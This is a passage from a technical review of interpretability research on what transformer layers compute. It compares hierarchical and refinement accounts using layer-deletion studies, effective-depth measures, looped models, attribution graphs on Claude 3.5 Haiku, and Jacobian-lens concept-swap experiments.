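Evidence for refinement would have to show that a feature's value becomes more accurate, as Greff and colleagues required in their formal version of the account. Suppose a feature for a singular subject should have a value of 3 in a certain kind of sentence. If it has that value from layer 10 to layer 20, the model is only storing it, but if its values range from 1 to 5 at layer 10 and from 2.8 to 3.2 at layer 20, the layers in between have refined it. The natural place to look for refinement is in the features that Gemma's layers process rather than carry over, but matching directions can't detect it. Matching directions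 also can't show which features combine to produce a new one in a particular sentence, which attribution graphs try to trace.

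## Removing, swapping and repeating layers

Another way to test the two accounts is to remove a layer from a trained model and run the rest. The model should fail under the hierarchical account but perform only slightly worse under the refinement account.

### Image networks with missing layers

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) removed layers from two image classifiers in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. The first was a 15-layer VGG network, in which each layer receives only the previous layer's output. The second had 54 residual blocks, each of which adds its output to a running total, as a transformer layer does. Deleting any single VGG layer reduced accuracy to chance, but deleting a single residual block usually made no noticeable difference. The few blocks that shrink the image mattered somewhat more. With ten blocks deleted, the error rate was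 only about 20%. The error rate also rose gradually as more blocks were shuffled.

To explain this, Veit and colleagues wrote out the residual formula in full. For two layers it is

h(2) = h(0) + F_0(h(0)) + F_1(h(0) + F_0(h(0)))

In a network with two residual blocks, information can pass through both, either one or neither, which makes four paths. Each further block doubles the number, so 54 blocks have 2^54 paths, and deleting ten leaves 2^44. Veit and colleagues compare the network to an ensemble of many shallower networks that do not depend strongly on one another.

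But a later layer may still depend on what an earlier one added, as with the plain residual sum. The evidence for independence is therefore the small rise in error, not the number of paths.

### Four stages in language models

Belrose and colleagues repeated the deletion test on a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models on a million tokens of text. They deleted each layer in turn and, separately, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining.

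The damage from deleting or swapping layers depended on their depth. Either change to the first layer was catastrophic and left the model spreading its probability over a great many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar harm in Pythia but not in GPT-2. In the layers between, both changes did little harm, and swapping two neighbours did less than deleting a layer.

From these results and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages:

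| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join tokens into words and names | Changes to the first layer ruin the output, and attention favours nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features from the context | Classifiers recover more properties of the text, but the logit lens barely approaches the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | From about the halfway point, more neurons promote particular tokens and the lens readout converges |
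| Residual sharpening | Remove features and candidates that no longer help | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The first two stages resemble the hierarchical account and the last two resemble refinement. To test for ensembling, Lad and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from one or more neurons whether the next token would be "ing". Classifiers that used several neurons did better than any that used one, and sometimes better than the model itself. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy and note that averages over many tokens may hide what happens to particular kinds of token.

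Those averages also weaken the case for refinement. If a layer is indispensable for 5% of predictions and irrelevant to the rest, deleting it would leave 95% of the accuracy, which looks like the loss of one small correction. A model could contain many such layers, each a necessary step for a few texts.

### Removing half the layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole blocks of consecutive layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. To choose a block of n layers, they looked for the one that changed the direction of the residual stream least:

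distance = arccos(cosine between h(l) and h(l+n)) / π

For example, a cosine of 0.95 gives a distance of about 0.10. The smallest distances were mostly between deeper layers, although the last layer changed the residual stream a lot. After removing a block, the researchers usually "healed" the model with a small amount of further training.

As layers were removed, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, hardly changed at first and then dropped sharply to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came after removing about 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. But the models' next-token predictions in ordinary text got steadily worse with each layer removed. A model only has to rank the right letter above three others to answer an exam question correctly, so it can still score well after its predictions have become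 much less precise.

Removing the deepest layers except the last was simpler and worked almost as well after healing. Without healing, accuracy soon fell towards chance. The remaining layers apparently contained the knowledge needed for the exam, but the last layer couldn't use a vector from so much earlier in the model.

### Shuffled, parallel and repeated layers

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) compared the middle layers to painters who pass a canvas down a line, each adding a few strokes. They rearranged the middle layers of Llama 2 7B without retraining it and tested it on five benchmarks. These were the changes, from most to least harmful:

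| Change to the middle layers | What remains |
|---|---|
| Replace them all with copies of the centre layer | One layer's computation, many times over |
| Skip them | Nothing |
| Give them all the same input and average their outputs | Every layer, but none can use another's result |
| Run them in reverse | Every layer, in the opposite order |
| Run them in random order | Every layer, with some pairs in the right order |
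| Average them as above, three times in a row | Every layer, with some chance to use the others' results |

The middle layers can evidently use one another's vectors, as refinement requires. They also do different things, since repeating one of them is worse than skipping them all. Sun and colleagues found that the repeated layer moves the vector away from anything the later layers received in training.

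They suggest that running the averaged layers several times helps because some layers contribute only after others have. A painter of wheels, for instance, may need to see a car first. The best number of repetitions was roughly proportional to the number of layers they averaged. But averaging M layers also shrinks their total update:

average output = h + (F_1(h) + ... + F_M(h)) / M

One pass makes only 1/M of the combined change, so a change of the original size would take about M passes. The proportional relationship could therefore arise even if no layer needed another's result.

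### Which tasks suffer most

Arithmetic and reasoning declined most in both studies. Sun and colleagues saw the largest drops on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and ARC, a set of science exam questions. In one maths problem, the version with averaged layers correctly set up three times $16.50 but gave $50.50 instead of $49.50. Gromov and colleagues found that scores on GSM8K fell as soon as they removed any layers from Llama 2 70B.

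This is what one would expect if calculations need their steps in order, but a single mistake is also more likely to spoil the answer to a maths problem. If a solution contains 20 important digits and the damaged model gets each right 97% of the time, it will get all of them right only 54% of the time. Gromov and colleagues have some evidence against this second explanation. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, its accuracy stayed flat as they removed layers, although it had many opportunities for error. However, a clumsy sentence in that reasoning may do less harm than a wrong digit in a calculation.

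The two studies disagree somewhat about HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description. Gromov and colleagues found that its scores, like those on GSM8K, fell as soon as they removed layers, while Sun and colleagues class it among the tasks that depend less on layer order. Both could be right if removing layers lowers accuracy slightly from the start but reordering them matters less.

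### Does the second half only refine?

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) examines how much later computation depends on each layer. In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of a layer's update relative to the stream dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Csordás and colleagues then skipped a layer s and measured how much the contribution of a later layer l changed:

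effect = |F_l(original stream) - F_l(stream without layer s)| / |F_l(original stream)|

Skipping a layer in the second half changed the later layers' contributions relatively little, but it affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. Skipping it only at earlier positions had almost no effect on later tokens. These results suggest that the second half refines the current prediction and doesn't produce intermediate results for later use.

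The way attention connects positions partly explains the last result. In an 80-layer model, a later position can use layer 20's output in any of the 60 layers that follow, but layer 70's output in only ten. This makes late layers a poor place to store information for later tokens, whether those layers refine a guess or complete a calculation.

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether harder problems use later layers. Their depth score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect e_l on later tokens:

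depth score = sum over l of l × e_l / sum over l of e_l

The score stayed flat as questions required more facts in sequence and as maths problems became harder, with 20 examples at each level. In another test on Llama 3.1 8B, information from every part of a sum remained important until about the middle of the network, and the model did not use later layers for later steps. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that the model combined partial results in order.

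They also fitted linear maps between the layers of two Qwen 2.5 models of different depths. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the deeper model seems to spread the same computation over more layers, as the larger BERT did.

But small models trained from scratch on maths problems did use later layers for later steps. So transformers can learn to do this, even if training on ordinary text does little to favour it.

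### Three measures of effective depth

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined effective depth in three ways: the layer where updates stop erasing what is in the stream and start to reinforce it, the layer where the logit lens's KL divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum, and the layer where the overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the final top five first exceeds 30%. The results for the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct were:

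| Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 (contest maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates start to reinforce the stream | 43 | 46 | 43 |
| KL divergence halves | 60 | 58 | 58 |
| Top-five overlap exceeds 30% | 61 | 60 | 60 |

No measure increased consistently with difficulty. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning didn't use more depth per token either, which suggests that their advantage comes from the text they write.

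Yet the effective layers end about two thirds of the way through the network by one measure and over 90% of the way through by the others. The first measure detects a change in how layers alter the residual stream, which may not happen at the point where the logit lens can read the prediction. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the lens measures are somewhat unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the KL measure put the end at layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 24 on AIME and layer 1 on GSM8K.

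### Family chains of two to ten steps

Curth and colleagues tested depth on a task with a more precise measure of difficulty, the number of family relations in a story. A story with two relations might read: "Ana has a son called Ben. Ben has a sister called Cleo. Therefore, Cleo is Ana's". The model has to predict "daughter". Longer stories had up to ten relations. Every answer was a single token, so the model had to find it within one forward pass.

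The tests covered pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters and used 100 stories of each length. In logit lens readings, family words became highly probable about two thirds of the way through every model. In most smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for easy and hard stories. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models with about 7 billion parameters, accuracy rose several layers earlier for the easier stories.

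Activation patching showed when information moved between positions. The researchers changed one relation in a story so that the answer changed, for instance from "brother" to "uncle". They then restored the original vector at one position and layer and measured, on a scale like Okamoto and Sarti's, how far the prediction moved back towards the original answer.

Information about a relation spread to later positions at earlier layers in longer chains than in shorter ones. Some of it also reached the final position at an earlier layer, but only in stories that originally contained just brothers and sisters. The models therefore used more layers to combine longer chains, partly by starting at an earlier layer.

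When Curth and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, the pattern became clearer, with correct answers to longer chains appearing in later layers. These models lost their general ability to predict text and did worse on chains of 11 to 15 steps, perhaps because they had run out of layers. Models with only their attention weights fine-tuned handled the longer chains and kept their language ability, but the logit lens showed little difference in depth between easy and hard stories. Patching showed that both kinds of model used more layers to combine longer chains.

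### Why the studies disagree

The studies measure different things. Hu and colleagues average over all the tokens of an answer, and most of those tokens may be easy to predict, even in the solution to a contest problem. A few difficult tokens that needed more layers would hardly affect the average. Curth and colleagues make this criticism themselves and add that the benchmarks differ in much more than difficulty.

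The depth score of Csordás and colleagues measures only effects on later tokens, so it would miss late layers that complete a calculation for the current token. The score also rises only when a model relies more on later layers, so a model that handled a longer chain by starting earlier would not raise it and might lower it.

The logit lens has the opposite weakness, because it shows when an answer becomes readable, which may be later than when the model computed it. The evidence from pretrained models also covers only a few of the larger ones, on one artificial task. It is enough to reject the claim that models never use more layers on harder problems, but it doesn't show that they solve the chains one relation at a time. Questions with an unstated intermediate step test that more directly.

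On ten-step chains, the lens's top word for Phi-4-Reasoning was correct up to 50% of the time in the middle of the network, but only 10% of the time at the end. The final prediction was often a row of underscores, like the blank in an exercise. Curth and colleagues suspect that the prompt format was partly responsible, because they gave the model bare stories without the chat format it was trained on. The late layers may have predicted that a blank would come next without ruling out "nephew" as the answer. The drop is therefore weak evidence that late layers damage the model's reasoning.

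### Models that repeat the same layers

Repeating one layer ruins an ordinary transformer's performance, but researchers can train a model to reuse its layers. Huginn, a recurrent-depth model with 3.5 billion parameters, has two opening layers, a core of four layers that can run any number of times, and two closing layers. The core receives the opening layers' output on every pass. Ouro runs its whole stack of layers four times, and its training rewards a good prediction after each pass. If the refinement account is right for any transformers, it should be right for models trained to reuse their layers.

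Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, applied the logit lens to Huginn on simple sums and found that the rank of the final answer rose and fell within every pass instead of converging smoothly. After the core's fourth layer, the lens gave meaningless words such as "friendships", but running the same vector through the model's closing layers gave digits. The answer can thus seem to disappear from a readout when only its format has changed. In sums like 2 × 3 + 1, the intermediate 6 did not clearly appear before the final 7. Without written reasoning, increasing the number of passes from four to 32 raised accuracy on GSM8K only from 3.1% to 4.9%.

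*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) found clearer signs of refinement in Ouro. The model's top prediction after the third pass already matched its final one for 92% of tokens. Harder questions took more passes. For a question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" ranked first after one pass. For a riddle about the currency of a country shaped like a boot, words for footwear appeared in the first pass and "Italy" in the second. The answer to 47 + 38 settled only in the fourth pass, although "eighty" had appeared after the second.

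These readouts depended on how the researchers built the lens. A Jacobian lens aimed at Ouro's final output showed mostly punctuation in the first three passes. The content appeared when they aimed a separate lens at the end of each pass.

Huginn's answers were readable through all 16 passes, but the model recomputed them from the input each time instead of storing an early answer and refining it. Wang and Reid tested this by switching the input that re-enters the core to that of a different question. The model answered the new question in all 30 trials, even when they switched the input after 12 passes. Its memory of earlier computation lasted only about two passes.

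In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined what happens within each pass of four models. In three of them, each layer's output settled to nearly the same vector on every pass, while in Ouro it kept drifting. Most of the models also went through stages like those of an ordinary transformer within each pass and repeated them in the next, but Huginn's stages were unlike those of any ordinary model in the comparison. So even a model built to repeat its layers can perform different steps in sequence within each pass and refine the result from one pass to the next. Greff and colleagues had proposed the reverse arrangement for image networks.

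### When there is more than one residual stream

Like DeepSeek V4, the new language model *Motif 3* (2026) has parallel residual streams, in its case four. This design, called hyper-connections, replaces the simple addition with

X(l+1) = A X(l) + b F_l(c X(l))

Each row of X is one stream. The weights c combine the streams into a single input for the layer, b distributes the layer's output among them, and A mixes the streams. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and don't apply directly to models with several.

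Suppose there are two streams, and the logit lens gives "has" a lead of 3 over "have" in the first and -1 in the second. If A averages the streams, "has" leads by 1 in both. The second stream's readout has switched from "have" to "has", although no layer has computed anything new.

In the constrained version of hyper-connections, the entries of A cannot be negative, and *Motif 3* describes every row and column as adding up to one. Mixing then leaves the sum of the streams unchanged, with a lead of 2 in this example. A researcher could apply the logit lens to that sum if the model also adds its streams with equal weights before the unembedding. If the model weights them differently, the lens has to use the same weights. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) trains different streams for different objectives, so a readout from one stream may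 not be a guess at the next token.

If the learned weighting in Kimi K3 lets each layer weight the earlier outputs differently, there is no single running total to apply the lens to. Deleting a layer is also ambiguous in these models, because the experimenter has to decide whether to keep the mixing or weighting that came with it.

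## Questions that need an unspoken intermediate step

Questions with an unstated middle step can test what a layer contributes more directly than removing the layer, which shows only how much the answer suffers without it. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would first work out that the state is Texas. If a model does the same, features for Texas should help to produce "Austin", and replacing them with features for California should change the answer to "Sacramento". But the model might also have memorised that Dallas and "capital" go with Austin, in which case it could start with a weak guess of "Austin" and strengthen it layer by layer.

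### How researchers trace the steps

An attribution graph shows which features led a model to a particular output on one prompt, and how strongly they affected one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build such graphs by replacing the model's feed-forward blocks with a network that is easier to interpret, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. If a_k holds the feature activations at layer k, the transcoder's version of the feed-forward output at layer l is

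output(l) = W_{1,l} a_1 + W_{2,l} a_2 + ... + W_{l,l} a_l

Training adjusts the features and the matrices W so that this sum comes close to the real output while only a few features are active at once.

The replacement is imperfect. In an 18-layer test model, the largest version chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. For the prompt they want to explain, the researchers therefore add the missing part back as error terms, which they cannot interpret. They also hold the attention weights and the normalisation at their original values. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms, and each contribution is an edge in the graph:

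edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can show what a head carried from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the head attended to "Dallas".

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas and capital-name features together activate features that promote "Austin".

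The graph describes the replacement network, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the "say a capital" features stayed about as active. The model then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, the model gave words that weren't capitals. Finally, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

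The answer changed to match the altered part, as the hierarchical account predicts. But the graph also has direct positive links from the Dallas features to the Austin features, so a shortcut seems to operate alongside the two-step path. If a memorised association gives "Austin" an early lead and the two-step path then increases it, that would fit the refinement account.

Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths in almost every prompt. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92 while another calculates that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. The estimate is a rough guess, but the model reaches the exact answer by combining it with a separately calculated digit rather than by gradually refining it across later layers.

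In another prompt, the model had to complete "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==". The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards "9" by default. Other features, which indicate that the expression has more steps, let later features use the 9 to reach 27. The 9 is an intermediate step, but someone who saw "9" in the middle layers and "27" at the end might mistake it for a wrong guess that later layers corrected.

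These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the Dallas example shows that a model can work this way, but not how often it does. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other groups have replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research.

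### Why a graph can look shallower than the computation

Suppose the feed-forward blocks in layers 10, 11 and 12 strengthen the representation of Texas by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, respectively. A cross-layer transcoder can represent all three changes with one feature that reads at layer 10 and writes to all three layers. The graph then has a single Texas node, and its edge to "say Austin" combines the effects of the three writes.

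The path from Dallas to Austin may therefore cover many more layers than it has steps. If layers 11 and 12 were refining the work of layer 10, the graph would combine that refinement into a single node. The graphs are good evidence that one kind of feature depends on another, but poor evidence that no refinement happens in between.

The design could also exaggerate shortcuts. A feature in an early layer might learn to write "Austin" directly into a much later layer, even if the model takes several more steps. Lindsey and colleagues note that edges that skip layers are much more prominent with this kind of transcoder than with one that writes to a single layer. The direct link from Dallas to Austin is therefore less certain than the path through Texas, which they tested by replacing Texas with another state.

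### A rhyme chosen before the line

An intermediate result can also be a word that the model will write later. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, so the model had represented possible rhymes before it wrote any of the second line, rather than finding one only at the end.

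The planned word affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, changing these features worked only at the line break and not at later tokens. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder failed to capture the plan.

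As stated for language models, the refinement account is about predicting the next token. At the line break the next token is "His", so "rabbit" isn't a rough version of that prediction and is closer to an intermediate result that later positions use through attention. But "rabbit" and "habit" are active together, which resembles the competition between WORK and WORD in the reading model, and someone could extend the refinement account to cover a draft of the whole line.

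### Deriving the Jacobian lens

Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of compute, and the logit lens and tuned lens are designed to show the next token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which is meant to find any word that a vector makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

The method starts with a small change to the residual stream at layer l and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at t and at later positions. For small changes, a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes the effect:

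change in h(L, t') ≈ [∂h(L, t') / ∂h(l, t)] × change in h(l, t)

With two layers left, and ignoring attention between positions, this matrix is

(I + F'_{l+1})(I + F'_l) = I + F'_l + F'_{l+1} + F'_{l+1} F'_l

where F' is the matrix of derivatives of a layer's output. The identity matrix I stands for whatever stays in the stream unchanged, and the logit lens counts only that. The other terms are the changes that later layers make as a result, and the last one covers effects that pass through both layers in turn.

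On a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes a vector's general meaning with its use in that sentence. In a question about a spider's legs, for example, a vector for "spider" might mainly raise the score of "8". Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the Jacobian over a thousand prompts, over positions t, and over the later positions t' that each one can affect:

J_l = average of ∂h(L, t') / ∂h(l, t)

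Suppose that the "spider" vector raises the score of "spider" by 1 in 20 out of 100 contexts, and raises "8" by 5 in one of them. The average effect is 0.20 for "spider" and only 0.05 for "8". The readout then uses the model's own last step:

JacobianLens_l(h) = LogitLens(J_l h)

Replacing J_l with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The tuned lens has a similar form, LogitLens(A_l h + b_l), but A_l and b_l are fitted to predict the output, whereas J_l measures how changing h would affect that output.

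Suppose, for example, that the final score of a word is a + c. The number a is in the stream at this position, and c arrives later from another position. A third number in the stream, b, has no effect on anything, but in ordinary text c always equals 2b. The best prediction of the score from this position is a + 2b, so a tuned lens would use b. A Jacobian lens would give b no weight, because changing b doesn't change the score.

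The Jacobian lens averages over contexts, so if a direction raises a word's score in half of them and lowers it equally in the other half, the average is zero and the lens misses the direction. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) analysed which directions the lens favours. They call these coherent features, which are roughly directions along which a small change grows through the remaining layers and has a consistent effect. In open-source models, the Jacobian lens found such features better than standard alternatives did. The lens might therefore struggle to detect a concept that the model uses differently in every context, however important it is.

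### Which lens finds the intermediate step

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one two-step prompt, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars" and finally the answer, "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but its readouts were meaningless fragments before 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% depth onwards.

Gurnee and colleagues explain how the tuned lens could report "red" early even if the model hasn't yet found the answer. Once the vector contains enough information to tell what kind of word the answer will be, the lens can report the most likely word of that kind. Seeing the right answer early would then be weaker evidence for refinement than it seems. "Mars" did appear in some of the lens's rankings, but below predictions of the output.

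In tests on six sets of prompts with known intermediate words, the Jacobian lens recovered these words best in every set, although its lead over the logit lens was small on two-step questions. The tuned lens came last. It found almost nothing when the next token was a full stop or a line break, where a prediction of the next token reveals little about the model's other computations. However, the tuned lens predicted the model's actual output best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens predicted it worst.

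The lenses also differed in how well they identified directions that the model uses. On two-step questions, deleting the direction that the Jacobian lens assigns to the intermediate word changed the model's output about twice as much as deleting the direction that either of the other lenses assigns to it. This makes it less likely that the tuned lens's early answers are drafts that the model later corrects.

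The comparison also supports the objection that the common words Gupta and colleagues found in early layers come from the lens. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens differed from the logit lens almost entirely because of the constant b_l, which does not depend on what the model has read. Gurnee and colleagues did not test Pythia or Llama in this way, so the comparison doesn't settle the question for those models.

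### Replacing a spider with an ant

The main test of whether models use these intermediate words is to swap one for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and the model answered "8". They then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the stream, leaving the rest unchanged. If the lens vectors for the two words were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the same swap would turn a stream of (3, 0.5, 2) into (0.5, 3, 2). After the swap, the model's top answer was "6".

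Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps used a replacement chosen at random from the same category. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%.

The "spider" vector might already contain some "8", so the swap might simply replace one answer with another. If so, it should take effect at the same depth as swapping the answers directly. The researchers compared the two swaps at different depths. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

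This is some of the strongest evidence for the hierarchical account, because it covers both the order of the steps and the dependence of one on the other. The failures are harder to interpret, because a model might have used a shortcut like the one from Dallas to Austin, or represented the concept in a way the lens vector didn't capture.

A second experiment supports the latter explanation for at least some failures. The researchers swapped one concept for another in prompts about different attributes of the original, such as France's capital, language or continent. The new answers matched the replacement in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps between countries succeeded, but none of the 48 between number words did. Swaps mostly failed where the lens had detected little of the original concept.

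The researchers also built vectors for the intermediate concepts without using the lens. They averaged the model's internal vectors over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways, then split each average into a part that a few lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part held only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's changed the answer to match the new concept in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering through the lens directions. The lens therefore seems to capture most of what the model uses for the second step, even though it covers little of the stream.

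### Working out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7

If an answer needs two unspoken steps, the hierarchical account predicts that they appear in order. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answered correctly. In the first third of the layers, the Jacobian lens showed no sign of 21, 42 or 49. All three then rose in the ranking together until around layer 71, where 21 reached first place. The next result, 42, reached first place about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, did so only in the final layers.

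The shared rise is consistent with some refinement, since the final answer was already rising before 42 reached the top. It could also mean only that the model was by then favoring numbers of about this size.

To test the order causally, the researchers changed each result at one layer at a time. Changing 21 affected the answer when they did it around layer 71, but not at much earlier or later layers. Changing 42 worked around layer 79, and changing 49 worked only in the last few layers. The model apparently uses each result within a limited range of layers, so a change made too late has no effect.

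They also drew an attribution graph of the same sum for Sonnet 4.5, using lens vectors as the features. It included a node for "doubled", which suggests that the model had combined "times" and "2" into one operation. Swaps then gave these results:

| Swap | Predicted result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top answer |
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top answer |
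| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 became the top answer |
| 4 or 17 for another number | A different first sum | Almost no effect |

The same number, 63, led to different answers depending on which result it replaced. This would be hard to explain if the model were only adjusting a guess of 49. The last row shows a limit, since the first addition seems to take place somewhere the lens can't read.

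Csordás and colleagues found no such order in Llama 3.1 8B, and Lu and colleagues found no clear one in Huginn. The Claude models are commercial systems and may be better at arithmetic without written steps. But the detailed evidence for them comes from one expression, so it shows only that a model can calculate in order within one forward pass, not how models usually do arithmetic.

### Three bands of layers

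The Jacobian lens gives different kinds of readout at different depths. In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues distinguish three bands:

| Depth | What the lens shows |
|---|---|
| 0% to about 38% | Little that a person can interpret |
| About 38% to 92% | Abstract concepts, including intermediate results and descriptions of the task |
| About 92% to 100% | The token that the model is about to write |

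In one example, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruit while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the middle layers showed "fruit" and "orange", but the final layers switched to the rest of "crookedly".

Several measurements put the boundaries at similar depths. In the middle band, the readouts concentrate on a few words, and the same word often ranks first for several consecutive positions. In the last band, the top word changes from token to token and matches the model's output much more often. The lens vectors also fall into three groups of similar layers. However, the transition is more gradual in some models, and measuring only 25 evenly spaced layers makes it look sharper than it is. An experiment with mixed input words, which doesn't rely on the lens, also showed a change at about 38% depth.

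The bands look rather like the stages that Lad and colleagues proposed, in which features come first and a prediction of the next token follows. But the shape of the curve depends on the lens, with the Jacobian lens showing a late jump towards the output and the tuned lens showing steady improvement. The two lenses were built for different purposes, so neither curve alone can show whether the prediction itself develops suddenly or gradually.

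Even within the middle band, a model can use the same concept differently at different depths. Gurnee and colleagues described croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and asked Sonnet 4.5 to name either the country or a different one. Deleting "France" late in the band made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Deleting it between layers 38 and 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. The model apparently needed the early representation as a fact in order to choose another country, while the later one was closer to an intention to say the word.

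### Deleting the readable concepts

If the model needs these concepts for every kind of task, deleting them should ruin everything. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position over a range of layers. They left out any word that was already among the ten most likely next tokens, so that they wouldn't simply delete the answer. In the strongest version of the experiment, the tasks divided as follows:

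| At or near normal performance | Worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Two-step questions, where accuracy fell almost to zero |
| Finding the odd one out | Analogies |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Trivia questions |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Summaries and translations |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets |

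On ordinary text, the model stayed fluent, and most of its predictions changed much less than on two-step questions. The predictions that changed often depended on something the model had to infer, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Its performance on maths problems dropped much less when it could write out its reasoning, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

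Gurnee and colleagues interpret the division as one between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. But the tasks also differ in format. In every spared task, the answer is one of a few options or appears in the text, while most of the damaged tasks require the model to produce its own answer. Performance on trivia questions fell, although many don't obviously require a second step. Testing two-step questions in a multiple-choice format would help separate the two explanations. Performance on exam questions also held up when Gromov and colleagues removed up to half of a model's layers, so it may just be hard to disrupt.

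A more controlled experiment kept the information the same and varied the task. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens directions. The model then said French when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. Only some of these tasks depended on the word "Spanish", although it was readable during all of them. The results were similar across eight passages.

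A model can have a readable intermediate concept and still produce its next word without using that concept, which limits how far the two-step results generalise. The hierarchical account explains the question about the author well, but the lens doesn't show how the model keeps writing Spanish. That might involve refinement or a hierarchy of features that don't correspond to words.

### Tests on other models

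Researchers outside Anthropic have begun to apply the lens to open-weight models. Wang and Reid used the original code to fit it to two looped models, Huginn and Ouro, and to a Qwen model. They read the looped models' answers with the lens and also changed the residual stream along its directions, and the models' words and answers changed as predicted. This is good evidence that the method isn't specific to Claude.

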